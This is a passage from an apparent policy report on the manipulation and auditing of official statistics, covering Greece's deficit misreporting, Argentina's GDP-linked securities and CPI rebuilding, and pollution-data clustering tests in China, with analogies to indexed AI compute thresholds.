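| Loan guarantees | 218 | Unwillingness to follow the rules |
| Cancelled swaps | 210 | Deliberate misreporting |
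| Treasury accounts | 192 | Not yet possible to judge |
| EU grants | 30 | Deliberate misreporting on 2 October |
| Other | 122 | None given |

The evidence of intent is strongest for interest, closed accounts and cancelled swaps. By March 2009 the accounting office's debt division had calculated that the deficit should include an interest adjustment of €495 million, but the tables that reached the statistical service showed €45 million.

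The closed accounts had held government money outside the main budget. In 2008 the government shut some of them, moved the remaining €300 million into the budget and counted it as revenue, although the money was already its own. The swaps were contracts to exchange future payments with a bank. Under the rules, a lump sum that a government receives for ending a swap early is not revenue, but Greece had counted €210 million of these sums as revenue.

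The accounting office told Eurostat that it had sent the correct figures and could not explain how wrong ones got into the tables. The statistical service then produced the office's e-mails from March 2009, whose attachments contained the wrong figures. In the entry for swaps, somebody had made the right correction and then cancelled it by entering the same amount with the opposite sign. Without those e-mails, Eurostat would have had only the two offices' conflicting accounts. The Commission found that officials had exchanged some other data by phone.

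The statistical service misreported figures of its own. Greece counts an EU grant as revenue when it submits a claim for the money. Any cash beyond the claims is an advance, which has to come out of revenue:

**amount to take out = cash received − claims submitted**

For 2008 Greece had received €4,599 million and claimed €2,933 million, so it should have excluded the difference of €1,666 million. On 2 October the service reported claims of €3,149 million, which reduced the exclusion to €1,450 million and the deficit by €216 million. The service attributed the change to new information about claims, but the unit that supplied the data confirmed that its figure had not changed since April. The correct amount appeared on 21 October, so the table shows only a small net effect.

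In a survey, hospitals had told Greece's statistical service about €3.28 billion of unpaid bills for 2005 to 2008, but the service reported €2.28 billion. It used the survey's full figure for 2005, but for 2008 it reported €535 million instead of €1,153 million. The service replied that it had less confidence in that part of the survey, that the health ministry had certified a total of about €2.2 billion, and that its national accounts staff had not taken the decision. Its doubts about the survey are a weaker defence because it did not apply them to the 2005 figure.

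The three items from the accounting office come to €960 million, about 15% of the revision. Adding the €618 million of hospital bills missing for 2008 brings the share to a quarter. Most of the rest came from weak records, disputed classifications and a decision by the new government.

That decision was the largest single item. The finance ministry instructed the statistical service to add €2.5 billion of old hospital debts to the 2008 deficit, over the service's objections. Nobody knew the true total, and the bills had built up over several years. The Commission rejected both the amount and the choice of year. A new government benefits if old debts are counted in its predecessor's last full year, though the Commission did not allege that motive. The finance ministry's side had pushed the deficit too low before the election and overrode the statisticians to raise it afterwards, which shows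 that a correction made after a scandal can also be wrong.

Weak records explain the error in the tax figure. Greece counted taxes collected in January and February towards the previous year, but those receipts were not yet known when the April report was due, so the service estimated them, and its estimate was too high. It is less clear whether weak records explain the €600 million revision to the social security funds. Greece blamed late survey forms, but the forms received by April already covered 90% of the funds' revenue and spending, and those received by October covered only 92%.

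The dispute over how to classify a €230 million loan to the agency DEKA was tangled. The new government decided to write off the loan and count it as spending in 2008. Eurostat objected that the decision dated from 2009, and that a transfer between two parts of government should cancel out anyway. But DEKA had probably booked the loan as revenue, in which case the correction was right, though for a reason the Greek government had not given. The rule on loan guarantees was clear. When the state pays a company's debt, the payment counts as spending, but the accounting office recorded nothing if it expected the company to repay it. Eurostat had been explaining this rule since 1996, so the Commission treated the breach as unwillingness to comply.

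### The 2001 currency swaps

Greece's best-known accounting arrangement broke no rule when the government made it. Part of Greece's debt was in dollars and yen. To calculate its debt ratio, Greece had to convert this debt into euros at the year-end exchange rate, unless a contract had already fixed the rate. The euro fell in 1999 and 2000, which made this debt larger in euros. Goldman Sachs says it restructured its currency swaps with Greece at a historical exchange rate in December 2000 and June 2001.

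Suppose Greece owes $900 million and a euro buys $0.90, so that the debt equals €1,000 million. In an ordinary currency swap a bank agrees to supply the $900 million when the debt falls due, in return for €1,000 million. Leaving interest aside, neither side gains at the start. In an off-market swap they use a different rate, say an old one of $1.00 to the euro. Greece now has to pay only €900 million for the dollars, and its recorded debt falls to that amount. The difference is a loan:

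**hidden loan = (900 ÷ 0.90) − (900 ÷ 1.00) = €100 million**

The bank wants its €100 million back, so Greece signs a second contract under which it pays the bank more than it receives. At 5% interest, an extra €9.6 million a year for 15 years would repay the loan. Greece still owes €1,000 million in all, but the debt statistics show only €900 million.

Goldman Sachs said the real swaps reduced Greece's recorded debt by €2.367 billion, from 105.3% to 103.7% of GDP. They also lowered the 2001 deficit from 4.6% to 4.5%, according to the NZ Herald's report on the bank's testimony to a British parliamentary committee. Dunbar put the face value of the contracts at about $10 billion and Greece's total charge at about $200 million. He described the loan differently, as cash upfront that Greece would repay in one large sum at the end. On either account, the swaps cannot explain how Greece passed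 the euro's entry test, because it was assessed in May 2000, before the swaps took place.

Dunbar considered the deal legitimate under the EU's rules. Government statisticians had wanted the value of such contracts to count as an asset or a debt, but the officials who managed national debts had won the argument. According to the European Commission, Eurostat published guidance on recording swaps and other financial derivatives in March 2008, and in May it asked EU countries how they recorded theirs.

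Greece's later failure to disclose the deal is harder to defend. In September 2008 the accounting office told Eurostat that the state generally avoided non-standard swaps and the few it had were very small. Greece first declared the 2001 deal in February 2010, after Eurostat asked about off-market swaps, according to American Banker's *Eurostat Wants More Access to EU Gov't Accounts*. Eurostat maintained that it had known nothing until then, but Central Banking's *Eurostat continues to deny knowledge of Greece-Goldman swaps* cites Risk's 2003 article and a Goldman Sachs official's testimony that Eurostat had been told.

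### Why the checks failed

Eurostat visited Greece ten times between 2004 and 2009 and published five reservations, more than for any other country. Some of this worked. A government that spends more than it receives must borrow the difference or run down its financial assets, so the deficit can be calculated a second way:

**deficit = new borrowing − increase in financial assets**

In April 2008 the two calculations of Greece's 2007 deficit differed by 0.6% of GDP. Eurostat published a reservation and sent two missions, and Greece raised the reported deficit from 2.8% to 3.5% of GDP, above the EU's 3% ceiling. But comparing the calculations only reveals inconsistencies between them, so it can't detect a hospital's unpaid bill that is missing from both.

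Eurostat's staff could have found such a bill only by inspecting the hospital's accounts, and they had no power to audit. After the 2004 review, the Commission asked for regular in-depth visits to every country and a general right to the information it requested. EU finance ministers, whose own figures Eurostat checks, agreed to less. Their 2005 regulation allowed in-depth visits only where Eurostat saw substantial risks or potential problems, and confined them to "the purely statistical domain", so the visits could not examine whether a minister had put pressure on a statistician. Greece's accounting office supplied many of the false figures, but Greece had never designated it as a statistical authority, so the EU's rules on statistical independence did not bind it.

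Eurostat had to accept answers that it could not verify. Before approving the 2008 deficit in April 2009, it asked whether Greece had understated its hospitals' debts, and received two signed letters from the health ministry certifying the figures. That same month, Greek officials assured Eurostat that two state companies, Themis and Tram, were profitable. If so, €50 million paid into them did not have to count as spending. In November, Greek officials conceded that neither company made a profit.

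The penalties were weak too. Greece could end a reservation by clearing up the issues Eurostat had listed. The Commission began legal action against Greece in 2004 and dropped it in 2007 because the specific grounds no longer applied, though it acknowledged that structural problems remained. Greece had just reported a 2006 deficit of 2.6%, and it kept the 2006 figure between 2.5% and 2.9% in every report up to October 2009. But Andersen writes that the deficit had been at least 4% every year since 1995.

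The warning eventually came from inside Greece's statistical service, whose head repeatedly contacted Eurostat between 16 and 21 October 2009 to complain of political interference. By his account, the accounting office first gave him figures that implied a 2008 deficit of 6.7%. He said he was then told to hold them back until the office had met the minister, and finally to send the higher figures regardless of his objections. Eurostat published a reservation about the Greek data on 22 October.

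Eurostat is part of the Commission, so the Commission had an interest in blaming the limits on its powers. Those limits do not explain why Eurostat failed to follow up a magazine article that described the swaps in detail. In December 2004 the European Commission (2004) had found shortcomings in Eurostat's work as well as in Greece's. Still, even the closest check of the tables would not have revealed a bill that was missing from all of them. The custodian of an AI efficiency index would have the same difficulty if it worked only from developers' summaries of their training runs, because the summaries could be consistent with one another and still leave out the runs that mattered.

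### A test of the digits

Statisticians have also looked for signs of manipulation in the digits themselves. Under Benford's law, which researchers later applied to Argentina's inflation rate, the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is:

**share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)**

*Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch et al., 2011) compared these shares with the leading digits in the economic data that EU countries reported to Eurostat. Greece's data deviated further from the law than those of any other euro country.

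The result fits what investigators had already found, but it would have been weak evidence without their findings, because some country has to come last in any ranking. Honest data can also depart from the law, for instance when a series changes so little from year to year that its leading digit stays the same. The test is best at detecting invented numbers, but much of Greece's misreporting consisted of omitting real bills or misclassifying real payments. The test can also miss an invented number if the leading digit doesn't change. When officials replaced €495 million of interest with €45 million, both figures began with a 4.

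## What happens when a payment or a legal duty hangs on the number?

In December 2014 Argentina announced that it owed the holders of its GDP-linked securities nothing for 2013. The economy had grown by 2.93% that year, and the government read the contract as requiring payment only if growth exceeded 3.22%. In March 2014 INDEC, the national statistics agency, had changed how it measured growth. English judges later rejected the government's reading and ordered Argentina to pay about €1.33 billion.

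These securities are the closest precedent for a compute threshold tied to an efficiency index. A large obligation took effect when an official number reached an exact value, and the debtor's own statistics office calculated that number.

### The terms

Argentina defaulted on more than $80 billion of debt in 2001. In 2005 and 2010, it offered its creditors new bonds worth much less than the old ones. Some creditors expected the economy to grow faster than the government's long-run forecast of 3% a year, so the government added GDP-linked securities to give them a share of the gains if it did. The euro-denominated securities had a face value of €18.9 billion, according to the trial judge in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (Picken, 2023).

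The contract contains a table with a base-case GDP for every year from 2005 to 2034, in 1993 pesos. As the appeal judge, Popplewell (2024), in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, explains, Argentina has to pay for a given year only if three conditions hold:

- **Level condition:** real GDP is higher than the base-case GDP for that year.
- **Growth condition:** real GDP has grown by a larger percentage than the base-case GDP.
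- **Payment cap:** total payments over the life of the securities stay within 48% of their face value, or about €9 billion for the euro version.

Base-case growth starts at 4.26% in 2005 and settles at 3% from 2015. The negotiators' first draft had only the level condition. They added the growth condition because, without it, a poor year could have triggered a payment if GDP was already far above the base case.

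If the conditions hold, the holders share 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeds the base case, converted to current prices. The size of the payment therefore hardly depends on how fast the economy grew that year. In 2013 GDP was well above the base case, so the holders would have received the full payment if growth had been 3.23% and nothing if it had been 3.21%.

By then Argentina had paid about $10 billion. It paid nothing for 2009 or 2012, when growth was 0.85% and 1.9%, and nobody disputes those two years.

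### How rebasing changes growth

To measure real growth, statisticians value each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year, so that inflation does not count as growth. Rebasing replaces that year with a more recent one. It usually also changes which goods and services statisticians count and how they measure them.

Suppose a country produces 80 tonnes of wheat and 10 computers in one year, and 80 tonnes and 13 computers in the next. In the old base year, a tonne of wheat cost 1 peso and a computer 2 pesos. At those prices, output rises from 100 to 106 pesos, or 6%. By the new base year, a computer costs 1 peso, and the same output rises from 90 to 93 pesos, or 3.3%. Both growth rates are correct, but the second gives less weight to computers because they have become cheaper.

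Argentina's growth in 2008 was 6.76% in 1993 prices and 3.10% in 2004 prices. The contract's table puts base-case growth for that year at 3.30%, between the two, so the choice of base year alone could have decided whether holders received a payment. A later base year can also raise measured growth. In 1956, the economy shrank by 0.18% in 1950 prices but grew by 2.78% in 1960 prices.

Argentina had good reason to rebase. International guidelines recommend a new base year every five to ten years, and by 2013 Argentina's was twenty years old. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had been pressing for the change since 2011 because it believed the old method overstated GDP, since private economists' estimates were much lower. In February 2013 it censured Argentina over its inflation and GDP statistics. If the IMF was right, the old method had probably cost the government money, because some of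 the $10 billion was for growth that had not happened.

The timing of the switch to 2004 prices is harder to defend. INDEC published GDP for the first three quarters of 2013 in 1993 prices. In August and September of that year, the economy ministry used forecasts in the same prices and budgeted for a payment on the securities. But on 27 March 2014 INDEC published the full-year figure only in 2004 prices, although it had the data to finish the year in 1993 prices. Popplewell noted that if INDEC had done so and begun the new series with 2014, Argentina would have owed the payment.

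Argentina's best answer is that the IMF wanted rebased figures by the end of March 2014. But INDEC could presumably have published both the old and the rebased series. INDEC also revised the growth figure after the decision, from 2.93% to 2.3% in 2016.

### The adjustment clause

The negotiators knew that Argentina would rebase at some point before the securities expire in 2035. They also knew that the table would then be useless as it stood, because it was in 1993 pesos. In the event, the wider coverage of the 2004 series alone raised measured GDP by about 27%. The contract therefore has an adjustment clause, which converts the table to the new prices:

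**adjusted base case = base case × (GDP in new prices ÷ GDP in 1993 prices)**

The investors and Argentina disputed which year's GDP goes into the fraction. The investors said it was the GDP of the year in question, so the fraction changes every year. Argentina said it was the GDP of 2012, the last year before the switch, and that the same fraction applies to every later year until the next rebasing.

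On the investors' reading the new series cancels out. The level condition asks whether GDP in new prices is greater than the adjusted base case. Write N for GDP in new prices, O for GDP in old prices and B for the base case, and the condition becomes:

**N > B × (N ÷ O), which is the same as O > B**

The growth condition simplifies in the same way. Experts on both sides agreed that the investors' version would trigger a payment only when the 1993 series would have triggered one. Under that version, rebasing would not affect whether Argentina had to pay.

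The table's growth rates stay the same under Argentina's reading, because multiplying every year's figure by the same fraction doesn't alter the percentage change between years. But actual growth now comes from the new series, so a benchmark written under one method is compared with a result produced by another.

| Reading | Base-case growth for 2013 | Official growth in 2004 prices | Payment due? |
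|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina: one fraction, from 2012 | 3.22% | 2.93% | No |
| Investors: a new fraction each year | about 1.38% | 2.93% | Yes |

The 1.38% comes from Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the negotiations over the securities as finance secretary. Together with the official 2.93%, it implies that the economy grew by nearly 5% in 1993 prices. Nielsen wrote in 2014, after leaving the government, that Argentina should pay. He later testified for Argentina, but agreed in cross-examination that his articles had relied on the investors' reading. Popplewell called this powerful evidence against the claim that nobody could sensibly have wanted such a contract.

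Argentina had serious arguments against the investors' reading. That reading would tie payments until 2035 to the economy as it was in 1993, and INDEC would have to keep calculating an obsolete series, which no statistics office had ever done for such a purpose. Nobody could know the benchmark for a given year until that year was over. The country might even have to pay during a recession. Argentina's expert gave the example of a hypothetical year in which GDP fell by 10% in 2004 prices but rose by 3.3% in 1993 prices. This is arithmetically possible but very unlikely, because the gap of 13.3 percentage points is almost four times the largest gap between any two of Argentina's series since 1950.

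The investors replied that Argentina's version was arbitrary. It would use the 2012 fraction to fix the table for years, though a fraction from 2004 or 2013, or an average of several years, would have been just as logical and given different results. They added that it would let Argentina influence what it owed by choosing when to rebase. Argentina answered that English law already forbids a party to use such a power for an improper purpose or on a whim. Popplewell accepted only that this reduces the danger. If a new method is ready in the middle of a year, a government can legitimately introduce it that year or the next, and a rule against bad faith would not stop it from picking whichever is cheaper.

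### Who won, and where

Four funds, which together held about 48% of the securities, sued Argentina in 2019, according to Stabroek News' *Argentina loses appeal to overturn 1.7 bln bill in UK securities case* (2024). Picken ruled in their favour in April 2023. The Court of Appeal upheld his judgment for €1.33 billion plus interest in June 2024, as Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds EUR 1.3 billion judgment* (2024) reports. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal that October, according to Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024).

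The judges decided the case on the wording. The clause applies if "at any time" INDEC uses another base year, it refers to "such Reference Year", and it puts "constant 1993 prices" in the denominator with no provision for a later base. Popplewell conceded that Argentina's version might have been the better design in several respects, but the parties had not written it into the contract.

The investors had also accused Argentina of producing the March 2014 figures in bad faith. Picken did not need to decide this claim once they had won on the wording. He added that deciding it would be undesirable because the accusation was serious and concerned a sovereign state. The courts made no finding either way on manipulation, but Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds press US courts to recognise UK judgement* could leave the impression that they found it, because it describes the investors' victories as rulings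 "over allegations that Argentina manipulated GDP data".

The investors won but still lacked the data they needed for later years, because INDEC had stopped publishing GDP in 1993 prices. Picken held that the contract obliged Argentina to supply whatever figures the clause required. According to a draft order in the claimants' *Application Notice*, he ordered Argentina in June 2023 to publish another GDP series, apparently the one in 1993 prices.

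Argentina won in New York, where investors sued over securities with the same terms but governed by New York law. Six hedge funds wanted $650 million for 2013. Judge Loretta Preska dismissed their claims in March 2024, according to Argentina's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell, because the contract's "no-action" clause bars investors from suing until enough of them have asked the trustee, the bank that represents all holders, to act. The clause makes an exception for unpaid principal and interest, but Preska held that a payment that depends on GDP is neither. Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Lose Appeal Over Argentine GDP-Linked Securities* (2025) reports that an appeal court agreed in July 2025. Neither court decided what the adjustment clause means.

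The funds obtained one order from the New York courts, which required Argentina to disclose how it had measured GDP in 2013. The price of some dollar securities then rose by as much as 107% in a day, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Argentine warrants more than double after ruling favours Aurelius*. Traders evidently thought the calculation might help the investors, or at least that the case was now more likely to succeed.

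In January 2026 the funds sued again, saying that holders of at least 25% of the securities had now made the written request (Buenos Aires Times, *Hedge funds revive dispute over Argentina GDP-linked securities*). In a separate New York case over later years, Preska dismissed the claims of nine funds in September 2025 but let the trustee pursue a narrower set (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025).

The London judgment is final, but in July 2026 Argentina had still not paid the holders, more than eleven years after the payment fell due. Maza (2026) reported in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* that a settlement with other creditors had cleared the way for talks to resume. The economy minister still called the matter a legal problem. The analyst Sebastián Maril objected in Noticias y Protagonistas' *Sebastián Maril* (2026) that a final judgment is simply a debt, and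 said that the IMF now treats it as one.

### Looking for a pile-up below the line

Researchers can't tell from a single growth figure whether somebody manipulated it to keep it below a trigger, but they can look for a pattern when many offices report against the same cut-off over many years. China's air-quality readings are the best-known example. Until about 2012, each large city published a daily pollution index. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue sky" day, and higher authorities judged local officials partly on how many of these days they had. The local governments ran the monitors and reported the readings.

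A clustering test starts by sorting a city's days into narrow groups, say five index points wide. The edge of a group has to fall exactly at the cut-off, so that days with 96 to 100 points are in one group and days with 101 to 105 in the next. The analyst counts the days in each group and draws two smooth curves through the counts, one using only the groups below the cut-off and the other only those above it. Each curve gives an estimate of how common readings are right at the line:

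**jump = ln(frequency just above the line) − ln(frequency just below it)**

If nobody has falsified the readings, the curves should nearly meet at 100 and the jump should be close to zero, because the weather gives no reason for the number of days to change sharply there. If instead the lower curve reaches 60 days per group at 100 and the upper curve reaches 30, the jump is ln(30 ÷ 60), or −0.69.

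The analyst then checks whether chance could explain the uneven split. If each reading were equally likely to fall on either side, about 45 of the 90 days would fall on each side, with a standard deviation of 4.7. A count of 60 is more than three standard deviations from 45, and chance would produce so uneven a split less than once in 500 tries. This slightly overstates the certainty, because polluted days come in spells and so are not independent.

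In *Effortless Perfection* (2014), the economists Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang applied a test of this kind to the readings of 113 Chinese cities from 2001 to 2010. About half the cities showed a suspicious jump at the blue-sky limit for PM10, the fine airborne particles that usually determined the index. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce such a result in five or six cities. Ghanem and Zhang also compared days with similar conditions and found that the suspicious reports tended to come on days when a false reading would have been hardest to notice.

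Even a very clear jump does not prove that anybody falsified a reading. Some causes are innocent:

- **Rounding.** If an office rounds 100.4 down to 100, readings pile up at the limit without any intent to deceive. The same happens at other round numbers.
- **The formula.** Many indices convert a measurement into points at different rates above and below a limit. The change of rate can produce a jump in the index where the measurements themselves have none.
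- **Real changes in behaviour.** A mayor who expects a reading of 105 can close a factory for the afternoon. The air then really is cleaner, and the reading of 98 is true.

Researchers can check for rounding by repeating the test at 90 and 110, where no reward depends on the result. They can avoid the formula problem by testing the original measurements. Real changes in behaviour are the hardest to rule out, because the same reward encourages both them and falsification, and both leave the same pattern. An independent measurement of the air can distinguish real changes from falsified ones.

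Reports of AI training compute would be ambiguous in the same way. If many developers reported compute just below a legal threshold, the most likely reason would be that they had planned their training runs to stay under it, which the law allows. A regulator would need data centre records to tell those developers apart from any that had understated their totals.

### What changed when machines sent the readings

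From 2012, China's central government installed automatic air pollution monitors that sent their readings to Beijing without passing through local officials. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compare the pollution reported just before and just after the change at each of 654 stations, which adopted the monitors on different dates. The air should not change abruptly on the day a station changes its equipment, so a sudden rise in the readings points to how people had measured or reported pollution before.

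Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had shown only about 74% of the true level (1 ÷ 1.35). Satellite measurements of haze showed no matching jump, which supports the view that the rise came from a change in reporting rather than in the air. Better instruments or different handling of faulty readings could explain some of the rise, so dishonest officials may not account for all of it. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after automation, which suggests that the earlier figures had misled some of them about air quality.

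The two Chinese studies detect different kinds of error. A clustering test finds officials who change a reading of 104 to 99, but it misses those who lower every reading by a quarter, because that shifts the whole distribution and leaves no gap at the threshold. A city that passed Ghanem and Zhang's test could still have badly understated its pollution. Automated monitoring exposed both kinds of error, but only because economists could compare its readings with those from the system it replaced.

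Automation also works best for quantities that an instrument can record. A sensor can measure particles in the air, and a data centre's meters can record how long its chips ran. No instrument can record algorithmic efficiency, because it depends on the choice of tests.

### A line that moves every year

Like an indexed compute threshold, the World Bank's cut-off for its cheapest loans and grants is adjusted every year, in this case for inflation. Countries with income per head below the line can generally borrow from the International Development Association, the Bank's fund for poor countries. The Bank calculates income per head largely from national accounts that the governments themselves compile.

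In *Does It Pay to Be Poor?* (2017), the political scientists Andrew Kerner, Morten Jerven and Alison Beatty asked whether governments understate national income to stay eligible for aid. They looked for an unusually large number of estimates just below the cutoff, and found signs of this among countries that depended heavily on aid. This evidence is weaker than the Chinese readings because a country reports only one income figure a year, while a city reports 365 pollution readings, and because income estimates for the poorest countries are so imprecise that they would scatter widely around any cutoff.

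Governments also have a weaker incentive to underreport income here. A country that crosses the line does not lose its eligibility at once, because the Bank also considers whether it can borrow elsewhere, and governments usually like to report that their people are getting richer. Greece's repeated reports of a 2006 deficit just under the EU's 3% ceiling look similar, but figures for one country and one year are too few for a clustering test.

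### How the three conditions combine

A sharp cut-off makes a small change in the number as valuable as a large one. On inflation-linked bonds, which have no cut-off, Argentina saved a little for every tenth of a point by which it understated inflation. To save billions, it had to publish a rate that shoppers could see was wrong. On the GDP-linked securities, a growth figure 0.3 points below the benchmark saved the government as much as one three points below, and a 0.3-point difference in growth is too small for people to notice in daily life.

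A custodian that can choose between methods may be able to avoid a payment or legal duty without lying. Argentina's growth in 2013 was 2.93% by one recognised method and nearly 5% by another, so INDEC could produce a result below the 3.22% trigger without inventing anything. If every defensible method had given more than 4%, only a false number would have avoided the payment, and investors could have looked for evidence of one. The investors' reading of the adjustment clause, which the English courts adopted, removed this discretion by holding the method constant for the purposes of the contract.

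A statistics office makes choices of method every month, usually on technical grounds. When a sum as large as €1.33 billion depends on one of those choices, the finance ministry has a reason to care which method is used, and outsiders have a reason to doubt the result even if the ministry never took an interest. Argentina's rebasing was overdue, and the IMF had demanded it. It still led to lawsuits in two countries because of the payment, and to an accusation of bad faith that no court has resolved.

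An indexed compute threshold could combine all three conditions. Suppose the original threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and after one year a custodian could defend an index of either 2.8 or 3.0. An index of 2.8 would lower the threshold to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and an index of 3.0 would lower it to 3.3 × 10^25. A developer that has trained a model with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have the full set of legal duties if the custodian chose 3.0 and none if it chose 2.8. The custodian would publish only one index value a year, which is too few for a clustering test to reveal whether it kept choosing the value that suited somebody.

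## What restored trust in Argentina's figures, and did it last?

Argentina's official inflation rate became credible again in 2016, after a new government replaced INDEC's leaders, suspended the CPI for about six months and rebuilt it. The government that had falsified the index had tried to repair it earlier, but that repair lasted only a few months. The rebuilt CPI has remained in use through two changes of president. But the government still appoints INDEC's head, and in February 2026 it blocked an update to the index that he had scheduled.

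### The censure and the 2014 index

The IMF's founding treaty requires member countries to supply it with accurate economic data. In July 2011 its Executive Board found that Argentina had breached this duty with both its CPI and GDP figures. The board issued a statement of concern in September 2012 and a declaration of censure on 1 February 2013 (IMF 2016). The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, notes in *Lies, damn lies* that the board had never censured a member before.

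The censure called on Argentina to correct both statistics by a deadline. It carried no fine, and Argentina, which had repaid its last IMF loan in 2006, was not asking for another. The government had already announced an agreement with the IMF on repairing the statistics in November 2010, but in September 2012 the IMF (2012) still regretted the lack of progress. The censure probably had more effect on the argument inside Argentina, where, in the Wilson Center's view, it made it harder for the government to dismiss its critics as political opponents.

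In January 2014 INDEC replaced the discredited index with the CPI-Nu. Moreno had left the trade secretariat by then, but the same government still ran INDEC. At first the new index showed monthly inflation close to the unofficial estimates. Within a few months it began to diverge from them, according to Cavallo and colleagues.

In April 2014 the government said it would stop publishing the official poverty rate. The last figure, for 2013, was 4.7%, while private analysts estimated that as many as one in three people were poor. Statisticians calculate the poverty line from the price of a basket of goods, so believable price data would have made the old poverty rate impossible to defend.

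The new CPI would have passed a test in its first months. The IMF took longer to decide, and checked Argentina's progress against a list of specified actions with deadlines. In 2015 the IMF's board found that Argentina had missed some of the end-of-February deadlines, and gave it another year. The people who could interfere with the new method were still in place. Comparing the index with independent estimates became informative only after the publicity around the launch had passed.

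### Starting again in December 2015

Mauricio Macri won the presidency in 2015 after promising to restore INDEC's credibility. He declared a "statistical emergency". Jorge Todesca became INDEC's director, and Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician the previous government had removed in 2007, returned as technical director. Todesca compared the institute to "scorched earth" and suspended its price indices, including the CPI.

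The suspension left wage negotiators, landlords and investors without a national figure. INDEC referred them to two other official indices, from the City of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis. Neither came from the discredited part of INDEC, though Macri had governed the City of Buenos Aires until that December. Without these substitutes, INDEC's new management would have had to either publish numbers it did not believe or leave the country without any.

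In January 2016 Bevacqua said that a new CPI would take eight months. In February she lost her job for the second time. INDEC published the new index in June, about three months sooner than her timetable implied. The two governments that dismissed her were from opposing parties, and the second did so while repairing the damage done by the first. Her second removal shows that INDEC's senior technical staff had gained no protection from dismissal, though it is not evidence that the new CPI was wrong.

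On 31 August 2016 the IMF (2016) praised INDEC's progress and said that it could lift the censure in November if the work continued. It had already accepted the GDP data. On 9 November, eleven months after Todesca arrived, it found that the CPI also met international standards and lifted the censure. The previous government had failed to satisfy the IMF in almost three years under censure, so the change of government probably mattered more than the censure did. The censure still helped the new managers by giving them a published standard to meet and an outside examiner whose approval was credible. INDEC later extended the CPI to the whole country, in a series that starts from December 2016.

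### Signs that trust had returned

The most convincing sign is that INDEC kept publishing figures that hurt the government. A few years after the rebuilding, the Wilson Center wrote that INDEC's numbers were accurate by all accounts, though they showed high inflation, a shrinking economy and persistent poverty. In December 2019 the Peronists, whose earlier government had falsified the CPI, returned to power with Fernández de Kirchner as vice-president. The new president, Alberto Fernández, appointed Marco Lavagna to run INDEC. Lavagna had run a consultancy that Moreno fined for publishing its own price figures, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits* (2026). Under Lavagna, INDEC reported inflation of 211.4% for 2023.

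Independent figures also stay much closer to the official ones than they did before 2015. In July 2026 INDEC reported monthly inflation of 2.1%, close to market expectations but well below the City of Buenos Aires index (Jueguen, *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja*, 2026). For October it reported 2.2%, above market expectations (Diario Jornada, *La inflación de octubre fue de 2,2%*, 2026). Inflation over the twelve months to October was 33.1% (Página 12, *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2% según el INDEC*, 2026). Four consultancies put November's rate near 2% (Slucki, *La inflación bajó en noviembre, pero se mantiene cerca del 2%*, 2026).

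The match with market expectations is weak evidence that INDEC's figures are right, because a forecaster who tries to predict the next figure will learn to copy any bias in it. The City of Buenos Aires collects its own prices, so its higher reading in July is more informative, but a single month from one city proves little.

Trust among households is harder to establish. In the 2012 experiment by Cavallo and colleagues, people reacted almost twice as strongly to news of higher inflation as to news of lower inflation, even when the news came from an unofficial source. The researchers suggest that the years of manipulation may have caused this. If so, people will be slow to believe good news even after the statistics office becomes honest.

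Full trust is also an unrealistic target. Cavallo and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which only 44% of Europeans tended to trust official statistics. In a US survey, 32% of respondents distrusted the official inflation rate, and their inflation expectations were 50% higher than those of other respondents.

Bond prices are a poor guide to trust in Argentina's figures. Argentina returned to the international capital markets in 2016, but the IMF (2016) attributed that to its settlement with creditors. The Wilson Center attributes a better investment climate partly to INDEC's recovery, and cites the $50 billion that the IMF agreed to lend two years after lifting the censure. But the government also freed the exchange rate and removed most currency controls in the same period, so it is hard to separate the effect of better statistics from that of the other changes.

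### What the rebuilding left undone

INDEC did not gain legal independence. The executive appoints its head, according to Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026). Ten years after the censure ended, the IMF's *Argentina Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) still recommended more independence for the institute, giving the manipulation of 2007 to 2015 as the reason. The censure had concerned the accuracy of two statistics, so Argentina could end it by publishing accurate ones without changing who controlled the office.

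The rebuilt CPI also kept weights based on what households bought in 2004, before smartphones and streaming services. INDEC ran a new household spending survey in 2017 and 2018 but did not use the results in the index. INDEC also still measures GDP from the 2004 base it adopted in March 2014, and has only begun preparing a new one, with help from the IMF.

### The postponed CPI of February 2026

INDEC had announced that it would use weights from the 2017–18 survey to calculate January's inflation rate, due on 10 February 2026. The government had promised the IMF that it would make the change in 2026. On 2 February Lavagna resigned. Hours later the economy minister, Luis Caputo, said that the new index would have to wait until disinflation, the fall in the inflation rate, was "fully consolidated", according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over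 new inflation index*. Caputo confirmed that Lavagna had left over this decision. Caputo replaced him with Pedro Lines, INDEC's technical director since 2018. INDEC kept publishing the monthly CPI with the old weights.

New weights can change the inflation rate even if every price stays the same, because the rate is a weighted average:

**inflation = (weight of goods × rise in goods prices) + (weight of services × rise in services prices)**

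The postponed index gives more weight to services such as rent, utilities and transport, and less to food. Milei's government was cutting energy subsidies, so utility bills were rising quickly and the new index would probably have shown higher inflation. Suppose goods rise by 2% in a month and services by 5%. Inflation is 2.9% if services make up 30% of the basket, and 3.2% if they make up 40%. If goods instead rise by 5% and services by 2%, the larger weight on services lowers measured inflation from 4.1% to 3.8%.

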